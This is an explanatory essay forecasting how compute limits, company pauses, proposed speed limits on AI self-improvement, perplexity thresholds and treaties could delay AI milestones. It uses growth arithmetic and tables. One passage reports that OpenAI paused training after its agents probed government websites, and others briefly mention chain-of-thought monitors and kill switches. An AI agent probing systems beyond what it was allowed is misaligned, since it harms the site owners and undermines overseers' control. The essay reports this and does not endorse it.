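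In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic had already built both models, so the order did not delay their creation.

Restricting one capability holds back a single domain while the others advance. A company might keep hacking exercises out of a model's training, for example, although a model excellent at programming would probably still learn much of the skill. Even if the company kept the skill out completely, the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would barely change, since the test for it covers 95% of remote jobs and computer security is a small share of them. AI research is the exception, because restricting it would delay all the slower domains if their progress depends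 on methods that AI researchers have yet to invent.

Export controls on chips mostly slow the countries that are behind, so they don't directly change when the leader reaches a milestone. Their indirect effect could be larger, because a leader that is further ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers worries about China partly by backing three export-control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security).

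### The arithmetic of a compute limit

Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms become 3x as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. If each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor brings the same gain in capability, the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of that growth. Ending the growth in compute leaves

log 3 / log 15 = 0.477 / 1.176 = 41%

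of the old rate. The same gain takes 1/0.41, or about 2.5 times as long, so a milestone that was two years away is now five years away.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact growth rates. If compute growth ended, 45% of the old rate of progress would remain, using Genewein and colleagues' estimate that compute grows 3.75x a year. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a guess that software supplied about half of AI progress over five years. If so, ending compute growth would double the time needed for the same progress.

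The true delay could be much longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the extreme case in which experiments are the only input that limits research. Algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth in compute. METR's time horizon also grows in proportion:

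new horizon growth = old horizon growth × (new compute growth / old compute growth)

where each growth rate is logarithmic. The table compares this model with the simpler calculation.

| Yearly growth in compute | Time for one year's gain if algorithms still improve 3x a year | Time for one year's gain if algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2.5x | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
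| 1.5x | 1.8 years | 4 years |
| None | 2.5 years | Progress keeps slowing, so there is no fixed time |

To check one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in roughly a straight line across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

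OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model has AI reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The projected slowdown is due to money, but a legal limit on compute growth would have the same effect in the model.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress they require happens after it begins. If the rate of progress halves two years from now, a milestone that is two years away at today's rate still arrives on time. One that is four years away takes six, and one that is six years away takes ten.

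These dates are already outdated because they assume a seven-month doubling time, and AI has since improved faster than that. The bigger uncertainty is whether compute is the only constraint. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which research needs labour too. If labour slows along with compute, the result is the same, but if AI keeps adding labour, research can continue to speed up. Their main model explicitly rules out a software-only singularity. *AI 2027* considers one likely, which would imply a shorter delay. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes a position in between, predicting that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

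The choice of rule matters more as AI does more of the research. Suppose automation has doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x a year to 9x, without needing more compute. Ending compute growth would then leave log 9 / log 15, or 81%, of the original 15x pace. After AI takes over research, a compute limit that looks strict today could slow progress only a little, while a limit on AI doing research would slow it more.

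### What a pause really costs

A one-year pause in training seldom delays a milestone by a full year, because other work continues in the meantime.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months |
| Research on algorithms | 7 months |
| Research on algorithms and the purchase of chips | Possibly only a few months |

In the second row, better algorithms increase effective compute 3x during the year instead of the usual 15x, so the company ends the pause behind by a factor of five. At 15x a year, growing fivefold takes log 5 / log 15, or 0.59 years. In the third row, the company has better algorithms and far more chips to use when the pause ends. It loses mainly what it would have learned from the models it did not train. Its next model could also be a much bigger jump than usual, which might be worse for safety researchers than several smaller steps.

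Companies can also avoid a national limit by training in another country. If the research behind the second row needs large experiments, a pause that covers those experiments would bring the delay closer to 12 months. Only a rule that covers research, chip purchases and training would delay creation for about as long as the rule lasts, and such a rule is much harder to enforce.

### Amodei's speed limit

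On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed slowing the process by which AI helps build its own successor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and wants Congress to require it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic's own version exempts safety research.

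If a company needs T days to build a model with the help of the previous one and must wait W days before using the new model, each generation takes up to T + W days.

| Days to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 2.4 times | 7 times | 10 times |

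These are upper limits, because people and older models keep working during the wait. The rule has little effect while each generation takes months, but a large effect if generations start to take days. This is an advantage for anyone who mainly fears a runaway loop, but the rule would do little to prevent a SAR from arriving, because the wait matters only once AI is doing most of the research.

The exemption for safety work is useful because banning AI from that work would slow the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But a better way to supervise a model can also be a better way to train it, so an inspector would often struggle to tell the exempt work from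 the rest.

### Laws and bills in December 2026

No measure that governments had adopted by early December limited the speed of AI research or capped training compute. The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the law presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, make them restrict or withdraw a model. Those powers apply to the European market, so they mainly affect release. They could delay creation if a company changed what it trains to avoid losing European customers.

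California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws. California's and New York's mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements take some staff time but don't force any company to stop training. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law but keeps its real commitments in a separate policy, which suggests that the framework does not constrain the company much.

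A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the three states' frontier laws with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. For three years, a related provision would override state laws on how companies build AI models. In September, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. No bill from the package had reached the House floor by then.

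The FRONTIER Act would probably slow development only slightly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safety measures early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the government can step in only at that late stage, the bill is unlikely to change when a SAR arrives.

Other bills go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). This could limit the damage from a dangerous system without delaying its creation. Senator Bernie Sanders and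 Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest bill, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). If the government enforced it, this ban would affect the date of superintelligence more than all the other bills together, but only in the United States.

A forecaster should not give much weight to the number of AI bills in Congress, because the dozens that Bullis (2026) counts in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* include some meant to help the industry grow.

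The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. If the auditor finds serious problems, a company might delay a model, but the accord doesn't require it to.

The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. Neither limits what the two countries build. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concludes from these reactions that a slowdown won't happen. The talks give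 some reason to think one is possible, since any treaty would need channels like these.

### Company pauses

So far, AI companies have done more to slow their own work than governments have. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The first step delays the creation of a model, the second could slow research that relies on the newest model, and the third delays only public access.

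Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also moved over 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If those employees would otherwise have improved the model's capabilities, the true delay could be longer than six weeks.

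How much the pause delays the date at which *anyone* reaches a milestone depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are. Suppose that Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay moves the date by six weeks, because Anthropic still arrives first. A six-month delay moves it by only two months, because the rival then arrives first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google, one of Anthropic's rivals, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

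OpenAI also paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. But by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz mentions in his weekly review. The pause either was short or came too late in that model's development to delay it for long, so there is little reason to move a forecast by more than a few weeks.

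A coordinated pause would keep rivals from overtaking a lab that pauses, but competitors who agree to restrain themselves may violate antitrust law. This risk is serious enough to have prompted *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). A law that requires everyone to slow down would remove the antitrust risk.

### The two essays on pacing

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three stages. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead three of Anthropic's rivals, expressed support.

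In the second essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: the speed limit, mandatory risk assessments, independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models, evaluators with "employee-like access", and capability thresholds that a company may not cross until its safety measures have improved. The thresholds could cause the longest delay because they set no limit on how long a company must wait. A company that reaches a threshold in June and needs until the following March to meet the safety requirement loses nine months, though there is no delay if its safety measures are already good enough.

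Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts they would work without stronger enforcement. He thinks any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but means little. He also reports that evaluators are not getting the full access companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This matters for the date because a threshold can delay a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has reached it.

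### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a way to define such a threshold. In a post of 22 November, he suggested that developers should agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token an 80% chance once and a 20% chance the next time would score 0.92. Lower scores are better.

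OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the results. The last column converts them to a typical probability, e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or capability | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
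| First model to start resolving OpenAI's open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Expected range for further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Developers would stop at the agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI much better. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. He thinks AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, so he wants the limit in place soon.

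Pachocki acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists: companies test on different data, the score doesn't correspond to any particular task, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. The last weakness matters most for the gap between domains. Under a perplexity limit, a company could keep using reinforcement learning (RL) to make its models better at mathematics and coding, while the pretraining that gives them broad knowledge stopped advancing. AI could then approach a SAR while making less progress in the slower domains.

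The proposal does not yet affect the pace. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it does not specify who would verify the scores or how to measure the required advance in monitoring. No other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when OpenAI published the post.

### A ten-year delay by treaty

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays ASI from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the agreement to an arms control deal that still allows AI safety research.

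Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the other was doing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls this joint system the linchpin of the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how verification might work. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Equipment to monitor them would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

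The plan also includes safeguards against a rush if the agreement collapsed. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or both would build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Without such a safeguard, the chips accumulated during the agreement could undo much of the delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that might delay ASI for decades. The treaty would be introduced in stages because its authors don't expect governments to adopt it soon. Such a treaty is unlikely, but it would have a very large effect. In a forecast, a 5% chance of a ten-year delay adds six months to the average date but hardly changes the median.

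### The case against slowing down

Opponents argue that rules would slow only the companies that obey them. Suppose a treaty freezes the leading projects, and a secret project obtains the 1% of computing power that governments can't easily detect. If its algorithms improve 3x a year, it would make up the hundredfold difference in computing power in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). It would probably need longer because a shortage of compute would slow its research, but it would need less time if it stole the leaders' methods. Evasion is therefore a weak objection to a two-year pause but a strong one to a permanent freeze. Plan A partly avoids this problem because the legal projects keep advancing, so a secret project would take longer to catch up.

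Foreign competition is a more immediate problem. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the six- to 12-month American lead would be gone within a year, and the date of ASI might move by no more than that lead. Chinese companies might slow down without American models to learn from, which would lengthen the delay. Domestic rivals are a problem too. One sceptic told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down", although Musk has since endorsed Amodei's first essay.

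If AI goes well, delay also means that people wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services. This is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete pause, along with his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The objection about delayed benefits is strongest against rules that restrict only the release of models, because the public has to wait while the company keeps developing the next model.

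Others distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials who control the kill switch honest. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors. That would be a serious harm, but the rules could still delay ASI, because a race with fewer competitors could be slower.

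Some regulation might bring the date forward. Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A hospital or bank that has avoided AI for fear of lawsuits might buy it once the law is clear, and AI companies would spend part of the extra revenue on computing power. If this raised the growth of compute from 5x a year to 6x, with algorithms still improving 3x, progress would be 1.07 times as fast (log 18 / log 15). A milestone four years away would arrive three months sooner. That is twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every new AI law delays the date.
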